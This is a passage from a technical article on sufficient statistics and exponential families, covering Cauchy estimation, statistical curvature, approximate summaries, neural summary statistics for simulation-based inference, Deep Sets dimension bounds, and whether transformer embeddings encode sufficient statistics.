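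The distances between readings have the same distribution whatever the centre is, so the new sample has realistic spacings. It loses only the connection between those spacings and the accuracy of the estimate. The estimate is more precise in samples whose log-likelihood has a sharper peak. The curvature at the peak, called the observed information, averages 50 with a standard deviation of about 8. The uncertainty in the centre is about 0.154 when the observed information is 42 and about 0.131 when it is 58.

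Averaging this mismatch over the spacings gives a total variation distance of about 0.3/√n for large n, whatever the centre. For 100 readings, that is about 0.03. So in any decision problem with losses between 0 and 1, using only the estimate instead of the full data raises the expected loss by at most about 0.03. With 10,000 readings, this bound falls to about 0.003.

The imitation samples follow, very nearly, an exponential family. Write θ̂ for the estimate. The joint density is close to

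h(x) · exp(50θθ̂ − 25θ²)

This has exponential form with one term, and it holds for every θ, not only in a small window. The joint density of 100 Cauchy readings is therefore within about 0.03, in total variation, of an exponential family with one statistic. But θ̂ isn't a sum of one term per reading, and the readings in this approximating family aren't independent.

*Defining the Curvature of a Statistical Problem* (Efron, 1975) measures how far a family is from exponential by its statistical curvature γ. If an exponential family is a straight line through the space of distributions, γ measures how sharply another family bends. For a single parameter, γ² is the variance of s′ left after linear regression on the score s, divided by I². It is zero at every θ only for an exponential family. For the Cauchy, the residual variance is 5/8, so γ² = (5/8)/(1/4) = 2.5.

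Building on Fisher and C. R. Rao, Efron showed that in large samples the maximum likelihood estimate loses the information in about γ² readings, a number that does not grow with the sample. For the centre of a Cauchy distribution, the loss is about 2.5 readings whether the sample has 100 or a million. For a normal distribution whose mean and standard deviation are both θ, γ² is 2/27, so the loss is less than a tenth of one reading.

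Approximate summaries are less reliable in small samples. *Generalized Estimators, Slope, Efficiency, and Fisher Information Bounds* (2022) finds that the median of 15 Cauchy readings contains as much information as 10.8 readings. In 100,000 simulated samples of 15, 95 per cent intervals around the maximum likelihood estimate missed the true centre 7.5 per cent of the time. The misses were concentrated in samples with low observed information, which one cannot identify from the estimate alone. Intervals based on the whole likelihood function missed 5.6 per cent of the time.

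*The Curved Exponential Family of Cylindrical Distributions* (2026) computes how much information is lost in summarizing data that combine a direction with ordinary measurements. The loss affects a single matrix of parameters, and all the information about most of the others is kept. The lost information accounts for only part of the extra uncertainty in small samples, so judging intervals by the number of readings lost can overstate their accuracy.

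### A sum that works only near one centre

The statistic Δ, by contrast, is a sum, but it depends on the reference value θ₀. For Cauchy readings and θ₀ = 0, it is proportional to Σ2x/(1 + x²). The table gives the share of the Fisher information that this sum keeps in large samples when the true centre is not 0.

| True centre | 0 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information kept | 100% | 98% | 91% | 73% | 29% | 0% |

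The expected value of the sum is largest when the centre is 2, so small changes in the centre hardly affect it. An analyst who can go through the data twice avoids the problem by finding the median on the first pass and using it as θ₀ to compute the sum on the second, but one who has to discard each reading as it arrives must choose the function in advance.

Using several sums helps, but no fixed list is enough for every centre. In large samples the sums Σg(x) are approximately normal, and they keep the part of the score that a combination of the functions g reproduces. They keep all the information at every θ only if the score at every θ is a constant plus a combination of the g's. Integrating the score over θ then gives exponential form. This approximate counterpart of the classical theorem requires that we record the sums with limited precision, because with unlimited precision a sum could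 encode the individual readings in its digits. Vos (2026), in *A New Look at the Classical Estimation Problem*, draws the related conclusion that an estimate should be a function of θ, such as the score curve, instead of a single value. Outside exponential families, no fixed statistic contains that whole curve.

If we know that the centre lies in some bounded range, however, the number of sums we need grows very slowly. For a centre between −1 and 1, we can write the log-density as

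−ln(1 + (x − θ)²) = g₀(x) + g₁(x)T₁(θ) + g₂(x)T₂(θ) + …

apart from a constant, where Tₖ is the kth Chebyshev polynomial, defined by Tₖ(cos φ) = cos kφ. The function gₖ(x) is never larger than 4/k divided by 2.414ᵏ, so we can drop all but the first few terms. The table gives the number of sums Σgₖ(x) that are enough to reproduce the log-likelihood of the whole sample to within 0.004, next to the cost of keeping only the maximum likelihood estimate.

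| Readings | Sums needed | Approximate cost of the estimate alone |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | 15 | 0.003 |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 0.0003 |

So for the Cauchy centre, the theorem's conclusion of an exponential form with a few sums over the readings holds to a good approximation over any bounded range, except that the number of sums can grow with the logarithm of the sample size instead of staying fixed. The noisy chain in the previous section behaves similarly, since most of the 99 numbers in its exact summary hardly matter.

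### Combining summaries from separate batches

We can pool separate samples by adding their sums, but estimates are harder to combine. The Cauchy batches {0, 0} and {−1, 1} both have a maximum likelihood estimate of 0. If we add a reading of 1 to each, the estimates become 0.26 and 0.78, so the original estimate and the new reading aren't enough to compute the updated estimate.

Liu and Ihler (2014), in *Distributed Estimation, Information Loss and Exponential Families*, studied how much this matters when data are stored in d separate places and each place sends only its own estimate. Each estimate loses about γ² readings, so the total loss is dγ² instead of γ². They proved that no way of combining the estimates can avoid the difference. For large n, the mean squared gap between any combination and the estimate from all the data is at least

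(d − 1)γ²/(n²I)

The best method finds the single distribution closest on average, in relative entropy, to the separately fitted ones. It reaches this bound and is exact for full exponential families. Averaging the estimates can fail even for these families. For normal readings with mean zero, averaging the estimated variances gives the right answer, but averaging the estimated standard deviations doesn't.

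Liu and Ihler's proof covers curved exponential families, and they say the theory extends naturally to other families. If we apply their formula to 10,000 Cauchy readings split into 100 batches, the separate estimates together lose about 250 readings' worth of information. Any combination of them typically differs from the full-data estimate by at least 0.002, about 16 per cent of that estimate's standard error. For the normal distribution whose mean and standard deviation are both θ, 100 batches together lose only about seven readings' worth.

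### What an approximate theorem would have to assume

Every ordinary model has a smooth summary with one component and a small deficiency, so assuming a smooth summary with D components and a small deficiency is not enough to give an approximate version of the classical theorem. For four Cauchy readings, for example, we can divide the line into cells 0.001 wide, separated by gaps 100,000 times narrower, and assign a different whole number to each combination of four cells. We define T to equal that number when all four readings fall inside cells, and to change smoothly from one number to the next in the gaps. T is smooth and has one component, and its value determines the cell of every reading unless one falls in a gap. If we then pick a random point in each reading's cell, we get a replacement sample with a deficiency below 0.0003, whatever the centre of the distribution.

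The exact theorem rules out this trick, as it does Denny's function, by requiring sufficiency for every sample. Deficiency ignores very improbable samples, such as those with readings in the gaps. An approximate theorem therefore has to limit how steep T can be, or how many different values we can distinguish.

Wentworth's proof extends smoothly if we put the approximation into the slopes of the log-likelihood. The proof uses a matrix of these slopes with one column for each variable.

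1. Treat the columns as vectors. With an exact D-number summary, any D + 1 columns span a box of volume zero. Suppose instead that the volume never exceeds a small number ε.
2. Choose the point and the D columns that give the largest volume, V. As in the exact proof, hold the neighbours of those D variables fixed, so that the space S spanned by the columns does not change.
3. If another column is at a distance r from S, it spans a box of volume Vr together with the chosen columns. So r is at most ε/V.
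4. The contribution of the moving variables therefore stays close to exponential form. The error is at most ε/V times the total distance that they move.

In this sense Wentworth's remark is right, and it applies to sparse graphs as well as independent readings, but the distances add up over the variables. If a million variables each move by one unit, the error can reach a million times ε/V, so ε has to be extremely small in large systems. A small deficiency also does not imply a small ε. The code for four Cauchy readings has almost no deficiency, but it leaves the matrix of slopes unchanged, still with full rank.

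Calling a distribution "approximately exponential" also means little unless we limit the number of terms. As with the 256-level sensor, rounding each reading to one of finitely many cells always gives an exponential family, with nearly as many terms as cells. *Bayesian Prediction under Moment Conditioning* (2025) bounds the information lost by such rounding by n times the worst error for a single reading. Mariucci's survey contains a sharper tool, the Hellinger distance. Its squares add up over independent readings, so the bound grows only with √n. For Cauchy readings it is about 0.1√n times the width of the cells. Cells 0.01 wide lose about 0.01 for 100 readings, and keeping the same loss for a million readings requires cells 0.0001 wide. Every sample is therefore close to some exponential family, but usually one with far too many terms to be a useful summary.

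### Counting bits instead of components

Hayashi and Tan avoid the problem with smooth codes by counting how many different values a summary can take. Suppose we toss a coin a million times. The exact number of heads has 1,000,001 possible values, so it takes about 20 bits to store. But the count would vary by about 500 if we repeated the experiment with a fair coin, so its last digits contain almost no information about the bias. If we round the count to the nearest hundred, 13.3 bits are enough. To generate a data set from the rounded count, we choose a random count near it and a random order of heads and tails. For a fair coin, the total variation distance between the distributions of the generated and real data is about 0.02.

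In general, an exact summary for d unknown probabilities takes about d·log₂ n bits, and an approximate one takes (d/2)·log₂ n bits plus a constant that depends on the accuracy required. Hayashi and Tan also prove that if the summary uses a smaller multiple of log₂ n than d/2, the error approaches its largest possible value as n grows. They average the error over a prior for θ, whereas deficiency takes the worst case over θ.

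Their result needs local asymptotic normality but not exponential form. If the centre of a Cauchy distribution lies in a known bounded range, we can summarize a million readings in about ten bits plus a constant. To leading order, a normal distribution with an unknown centre in a bounded range needs the same number of bits, so the exponential family has no advantage by this measure.

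## What neural networks that learn summaries show

Scientists often need a short summary of data from a model for which the classical theorem rules out a small sufficient statistic. Many now train neural networks on simulated data to produce such summaries, and the results show how useful these can be without being exact.

### Inference from simulations

Suppose a biologist models predators and prey with random births and deaths. Given four rates, a computer can simulate both populations at 151 points in time. But the likelihood of an observed record is a sum over every sequence of births and deaths that could have produced it, and there are far too many to add up. Simulation-based inference estimates the posterior from simulations alone. A simple version, approximate Bayesian computation, repeats three steps:

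1. Draw values of the parameters from the prior.
2. Simulate a data set with those values.
3. Keep the values if the simulated data are close enough to the observed data.

The values we keep are approximately a sample from the posterior. However, almost no simulation comes close to the observed record in all 302 numbers, so researchers compare short summaries of the data instead. *Summary Statistics in Approximate Bayesian Computation* (Prangle, 2015) reviews the theory. With q numbers in the summary and N simulations, the mean squared error of an estimate shrinks in proportion to N^(−4/(q+4)). Cutting the error tenfold takes about 32 times as many simulations if q is 2, a million times as many if q is 20, and about 10⁷⁶ times as many if we compare all 302 numbers.

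Exact summaries are rarely available in such problems. Exponential families usually have likelihoods that we can compute, so simulation is mostly used for other models. There are exceptions, such as large Ising models, whose normalizing constant Z is hard to compute. Prangle concludes that the classical theorem strongly suggests the other models have no low-dimensional sufficient statistic. The theorem doesn't prove this for the predator–prey record, because it covers only independent observations and the record is a time series.

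### What the posterior mean keeps and loses

Early users chose summaries by hand. In 2012 Paul Fearnhead and Dennis Prangle proposed using an estimate of the posterior mean of the parameters, which has one component per parameter. To compute this estimate, we simulate many pairs of a parameter value θ and a data set x, then choose the function s(x) that minimizes the average squared distance between s(x) and θ (Pacchiardi and Dutta, 2022, *Score Matched Neural Exponential Families for Likelihood-Free Inference*). With enough simulations and a flexible enough function, s(x) is the posterior mean. Fearnhead and Prangle fitted s(x) by linear regression, and later researchers used neural networks.

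The posterior mean is the best estimate of θ under squared error, but reducing the data to this number can lose everything else in the posterior, including its width, skew and number of peaks. Take two Cauchy readings with an unknown centre and a nearly flat prior. The samples {0, 0} and {−1, 1} both have a posterior mean of 0, but their posterior variances are 1 and 2. If we keep only the posterior mean, both samples lead to the same posterior. The summary also depends on the prior, so someone with a different prior generally can't recover their own posterior mean from it.

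In some exponential families, the posterior mean is a sufficient statistic. For Poisson counts with a conjugate prior, for example, it is a linear function of the sum of the counts. But for a normal distribution whose mean and standard deviation are both θ, the posterior mean is one number and a sufficient statistic needs two. Judged by deficiency, which covers every decision problem with bounded losses, the posterior mean can be a poor summary even though it is optimal for estimating θ under squared-error loss.

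### Other ways to train a summary

A second approach maximizes the mutual information between the summary and the parameter, a measure of how much one reveals about the other. Bansal, Poudel and Scott (2026), in *Intrinsic Information Rates of Summaries in Simulation-Based Inference*, give the identity behind it. For data Y and a summary S,

average KL(posterior given Y ‖ posterior given S) = I(θ; Y) − I(θ; S)

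Here KL is relative entropy and I is mutual information. The left side is zero only if S leaves the posterior unchanged, so the summary with the most information about θ distorts the posterior least. In practice, one network computes S, and a second network turns S into a probability density for θ. Researchers train both to give high density to the θ that produced each simulation. BayesFlow, a 2020 system by Stefan Radev and colleagues, works this way. Yanzhi Chen and colleagues (2021) instead maximized a substitute for mutual information that is easier to estimate.

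Pacchiardi and Dutta use the exponential form directly. They approximate the likelihood by

p(x | θ) ≈ exp(η(θ) · f(x)) / Z(θ)

where η and f are neural networks, f has one component per parameter plus one for the factor h(x), and x is a whole data set. They cannot compute Z, so they use score matching, which fits the slopes of ln p with respect to the data. Z does not depend on x, so it drops out of those slopes. They then use f(x) as the summary. In their tests on three exponential families, two time series and a weather model, this worked as well as the existing methods or better.

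They justify the choice by saying that exponential families are the largest class with sufficient statistics of a fixed size. That is true of many independent observations, under the theorem's conditions, but here the family has to describe a single data set whose parts may depend on one another. Wentworth's generalized theorem allows exception variables for such data, and the chain of noisy copies requires them, but the neural family has none. With enough components, a family of this kind can approximate any conditional density, but then the summary is no longer short.

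### Benchmarks from 2026

Li and Tang (2026) compared several training methods in *Neural Estimation of Summary Statistics for Simulation-Based Inference with Non-asymptotic Guarantees*. Their own method replaces relative entropy with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between distributions that we can estimate from samples, so the second network doesn't have to produce a density. A "sliced" version compares the distributions along random directions, which takes less computation. Their summaries had two components per parameter, while the posterior mean has one. The last two columns include a final refinement that runs approximate Bayesian computation on the observed data with the learned summary.

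| Problem | Data | Parameters | Measure of error | Posterior mean | Relative entropy | Sliced MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior with four peaks | 100 points on a sphere | 5 | Squared MMD from true posterior | 0.099 | 0.020 | 0.015 |
| Epidemic | 80 noisy infection counts | 2 | Average error in parameters | 0.051 | 0.042 | 0.034 |
| Predators and prey | 151 pairs of population sizes | 4 | Average error in parameters | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
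| Radio signals | 100 signals of 801 values | 4 | Error in predicted average signal | 8.94 | 4.61 | 4.12 |

The posterior mean does badly in the first problem because the data don't reveal the signs of two of the parameters. The posterior is symmetric in those signs, so the posterior means of both parameters are always zero. This problem also has an exact summary, a sufficient statistic with five components. The network had ten outputs, but five combinations of them accounted for over 95 per cent of their variance. The network therefore used about as many dimensions as the exact summary, although this doesn't prove that its outputs capture the same quantities.

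In the epidemic problem, the networks were trained on only 768 simulations. Before refinement, the 95 per cent intervals from relative-entropy training contained the true transmission rate in only 68 per cent of runs, compared with 95 per cent when the summary was the posterior mean, so a simpler summary can be safer when simulations are scarce. In the predator–prey problem, a network given nine expert-chosen summaries had an average error of 0.32, twice that of the sliced MMD method.

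The radio data are real measurements that the simulator is known to describe imperfectly. Refinement reduced the error of the sliced MMD method from 5.08 to 4.12, compared with 6.48 for a method designed for misspecified simulators. Li and Tang take this as a sign that summary networks perform better on unfamiliar data than the networks that turn summaries into posteriors. But the error measures how well the fitted simulator predicts the average signal, and there are no true parameter values to check the posterior against. Pacchiardi and Dutta warn that their approximation is valid only near the simulated data and can assign a high likelihood to an observation that the model could never produce.

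Li and Tang also prove that a network can learn a summary that has one component per parameter and is nearly sufficient in large samples, even for smooth models that are not exponential families. With one parameter and one number per observation, the number of simulations that is enough to guarantee this grows roughly as n^3.5, where n is the sample size. Without a summary, standard theory suggests that the number would grow exponentially with n.

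### Summaries that nobody trained

*Compressed Simulation-Based Inference* (Wieck-Sosa and Shalizi, 2026) shows that a summary does not always have to be learned. Each of its summaries combines neighbouring readings with random weights, adds a random phase, takes the cosine, and averages the result over the time series. For a model with p parameters, 2p + 1 such averages are enough for the posterior to concentrate on the true values as the series grows, if the model is smooth enough and the dependence between readings fades as they get further apart in time. In four time-series models with two to four parameters, the random summaries did about as well as the better of two trained networks and took less computing.

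Requiring the posterior to concentrate on the true parameter value is much weaker than requiring the summaries to be sufficient. Suppose we keep only the averages of cos 0.8x and sin 0.8x for a large Cauchy sample, and the centre is known to lie in a range shorter than one period, about 7.9 units. These two averages locate the centre more and more precisely as the sample grows, but they keep only 65 per cent of the Fisher information, so the posterior stays about 24 per cent wider than the exact one. Wieck-Sosa and Shalizi prove that the distance between their posterior and the exact one tends to zero. This can happen despite such a loss, because both posteriors shrink to the same point.

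Counting components can also mislead when comparing trained networks, because a long list of noisy numbers can carry less information than one precise number. Bansal and colleagues therefore measure a summary by the mutual information between it and the data, whereas Hayashi and Tan counted its possible values. Suppose the centre of a normal distribution has a prior ten times as wide as the noise. To keep the average relative entropy from the exact posterior at 0.01, a summary needs at least about 9.5 bits for 100 readings and 16 bits for a million, although the sample mean is one number in both cases.

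If no data set rules out any parameter value, the best summary within a limited number of bits provably always includes some random noise. This requirement on the data is the same kind of condition as the common range in the classical theorem. For eight tosses of a coin, a check of all 21,147 ways of grouping the possible numbers of heads found that a noisy summary lost up to 0.036 nats (about 0.052 bits) less information than any mixture of these groupings. On four simulators, noisy summaries also beat deterministic ones that carried the same amount of information, and the ranking of network designs changed with the number of bits allowed. A benchmark that fixes only the number of components in the summary may therefore favor a network because its summary carries more information.

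### Networks that add up over a set

When the order of the data doesn't matter, a common design is Deep Sets, which Manzil Zaheer and colleagues introduced in 2017. It computes

output = ρ(φ(x₁) + … + φ(xₙ))

where φ turns each reading into a list of N numbers, the hidden dimensions, and ρ turns the total into the output. An exponential family fits this design exactly, with φ = g and ρ computing the posterior from the sums.

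Wagstaff, Fuchs and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Approximation of Functions on Sets*, proved that N = n is enough to represent every continuous function of n numbers that ignores their order, and that no smaller N is. Zaheer's group had already shown that power sums make N = n + 1 enough. The lower bound comes from the maximum. Suppose φ and ρ are continuous and the network outputs the largest reading:

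1. The total determines the largest reading. For {1, 2, 3, 6}, this is 6.
2. Subtract φ(6) from the total and add φ of some number below all the readings. The new total determines the largest remaining reading, 3.
3. Repeating this recovers every reading, so the total determines the whole sorted sample.
4. The total is a continuous function of the sample, and no continuous one-to-one function maps n dimensions into fewer than n.

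The classical theorem also depends on a limit to how much information a regular function can preserve in a few numbers, but it applies to one family of distributions at a time. Suppose the family meets the theorem's conditions, φ is smooth, and the network computes the exact posterior for a prior that is positive everywhere. If N is less than n, the total is a smooth sufficient statistic with N components, so the family is exponential. The Cauchy family is not exponential, so the network needs at least n hidden dimensions for Cauchy readings.

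The two results differ for the uniform distributions between 0 and θ. The maximum of n observations is a sufficient statistic with one component, but a Deep Sets network needs n hidden dimensions to compute it exactly because it combines the observations through a sum. A network that took the larger of two numbers at each step would need only one dimension.

The network can still approximate the maximum with one dimension, using (1/a) · ln Σe^(ax). For {1, 2, 3, 6} and a = 1, this gives 6.07, and the error is at most (ln n)/a. But Wagstaff and colleagues show that some functions can't be approximated well with fewer than n hidden dimensions. One is the largest reading minus the second largest plus the third largest, and so on. On readings between −1 and 1, such a network's worst-case error is at least as large as that of always outputting the best constant.

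*Embedding Dimension Lower Bounds for Universality of Deep Sets and Janossy Pooling* (Sved, Nambiar and Siegel, 2026) extended the lower bound to points with d coordinates, showing that N must be at least d(n − 1). For 100 points in three-dimensional space, N must be at least 297, while an earlier construction needs 601. If φ takes two points at once as input, as in transformers, the proven minimum grows only with the square root of dn.

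These bounds apply to a network that must be able to handle every order-independent function. A particular posterior can be much easier to approximate. For example, ten sums can nearly replace 100 Cauchy readings when the centre lies in a narrow range.

### Whether language models store sufficient statistics

A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the embedding, and predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from it. If the prediction is perfect, the embedding must contain a predictive sufficient statistic, a summary that predicts the next token as well as all the text so far does. Zhang, Li and Griffiths (2024) tested this in *What Should Embeddings Embed?* on small transformers trained on artificial sequences instead of text. They then trained a probe, a simple model, to predict a chosen quantity from the 128-number embedding.

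For sequences from normal, coin-toss and exponential distributions with unknown parameters, the probe recovered the sufficient statistics, even when the parameters came from a different prior than in training. The probe could recover the tenth reading from that reading's embedding, but not the previous nine, so the embedding didn't just store the data. In a model with hidden states, the probe found the most probable next state with 91 per cent accuracy. Its accuracy was 81 per cent at best on the single most likely history of states, which the prediction doesn't require.

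In the last test, the data were points drawn uniformly from one of 784 rectangles. Like the uniform distributions between 0 and θ, this family has a short summary even though it is not exponential. The summary is the lowest and highest coordinates in each direction. From 50 points, the probe identified the rectangle 99.5 per cent of the time. When the rectangles had unequal widths, accuracy fell to 88.5 per cent.

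So transformers can learn short sufficient statistics in families that have them, whether or not the families are exponential. Every family in these tests had a short summary. Testing one without a short summary would not be very informative, because the network could use an approximate one instead. For example, an exact smooth summary of 500 Cauchy readings would not fit in a 128-number embedding, but the few sums that are nearly as good for a narrow range of centres would. A probe also shows only that the information is present, not that the network stores it as a sum over tokens or uses it.

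*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) points out that tests on natural language can't distinguish Bayesian computation from learned shortcuts, because nobody knows the true posterior for real text. According to *Learning Source Structure* (2026), earlier experiments found that transformers match Bayesian predictions for the kinds of function they trained on but not for other kinds. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) proves that if the network's internal state encodes the posterior probabilities of the possible tasks, two further layers are enough to approximate the Bayesian prediction. That shows the computation is possible, but *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) treats whether it explains how transformers predict in general as an open problem.

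Exponential form in a language model's output would in any case be weak evidence that the text itself has a short sufficient statistic, because language models have this form by construction. The final layer usually takes the dot product of the embedding with a vector for each token and exponentiates the result. The distribution of the next token is therefore an exponential family, with the embedding as the natural parameters and the token vectors as g, even in an untrained network.
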